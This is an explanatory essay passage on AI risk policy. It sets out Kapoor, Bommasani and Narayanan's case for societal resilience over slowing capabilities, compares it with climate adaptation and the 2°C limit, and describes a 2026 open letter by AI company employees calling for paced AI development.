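Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, doubt that slowing AI's capabilities should be the main defence. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by people and organisations. A new drug, for example, still has to go through years of trials. They want to reform institutions such as drug regulators and build resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They call resilience the most neglected part of managing AI risk. They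 also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, in which case limits on a few leading companies would protect people only for a while.

Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to automating its own development. When their group asked AI agents to do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR found faster progress at Anthropic, but on well-specified tasks. This is consistent with the view of Kapoor and colleagues, who see a growing gap between such tasks and open-ended ones.

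Their argument also weakens the case against delay. If hospitals and regulators determine how soon patients benefit from AI, getting a more capable model a year later harms patients less than Bostrom's calculation suggests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down "can buy valuable time", though they object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

Resilience to AI harms is the counterpart of adaptation in climate policy. It is a good response to harms that come as many separate incidents, such as cyberattacks on hospitals, and it is useful even if every estimate of extinction risk is wrong. It helps much less against a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, just as sea walls do little against the collapse of an ice sheet. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe has even a 1 percent chance of happening would want risk limits as well.

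### Who agrees

European governments adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, and the rest of the world accepted it only in 2010, at a UN conference. By then scientists had been measuring carbon dioxide continuously for half a century. Governments discussing AI in Seoul in 2024 said only that they intended to identify thresholds for severe risk.

According to *DW11's Shortform* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter in 2026 asking the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but no chief executives. They asked for help developing "the technical and governance tools" to slow down, which suggests they did not think those tools existed yet. Kaplan and Pachocki both want to pace frontier AI development but disagree about how far loss can serve as the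 measure. Meta refused to sign the EU's code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

This agreement covers the need for limits on AI risk, but not what to measure or where to set them. In the Paris Agreement, governments at least agreed on a temperature limit, which was to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels.
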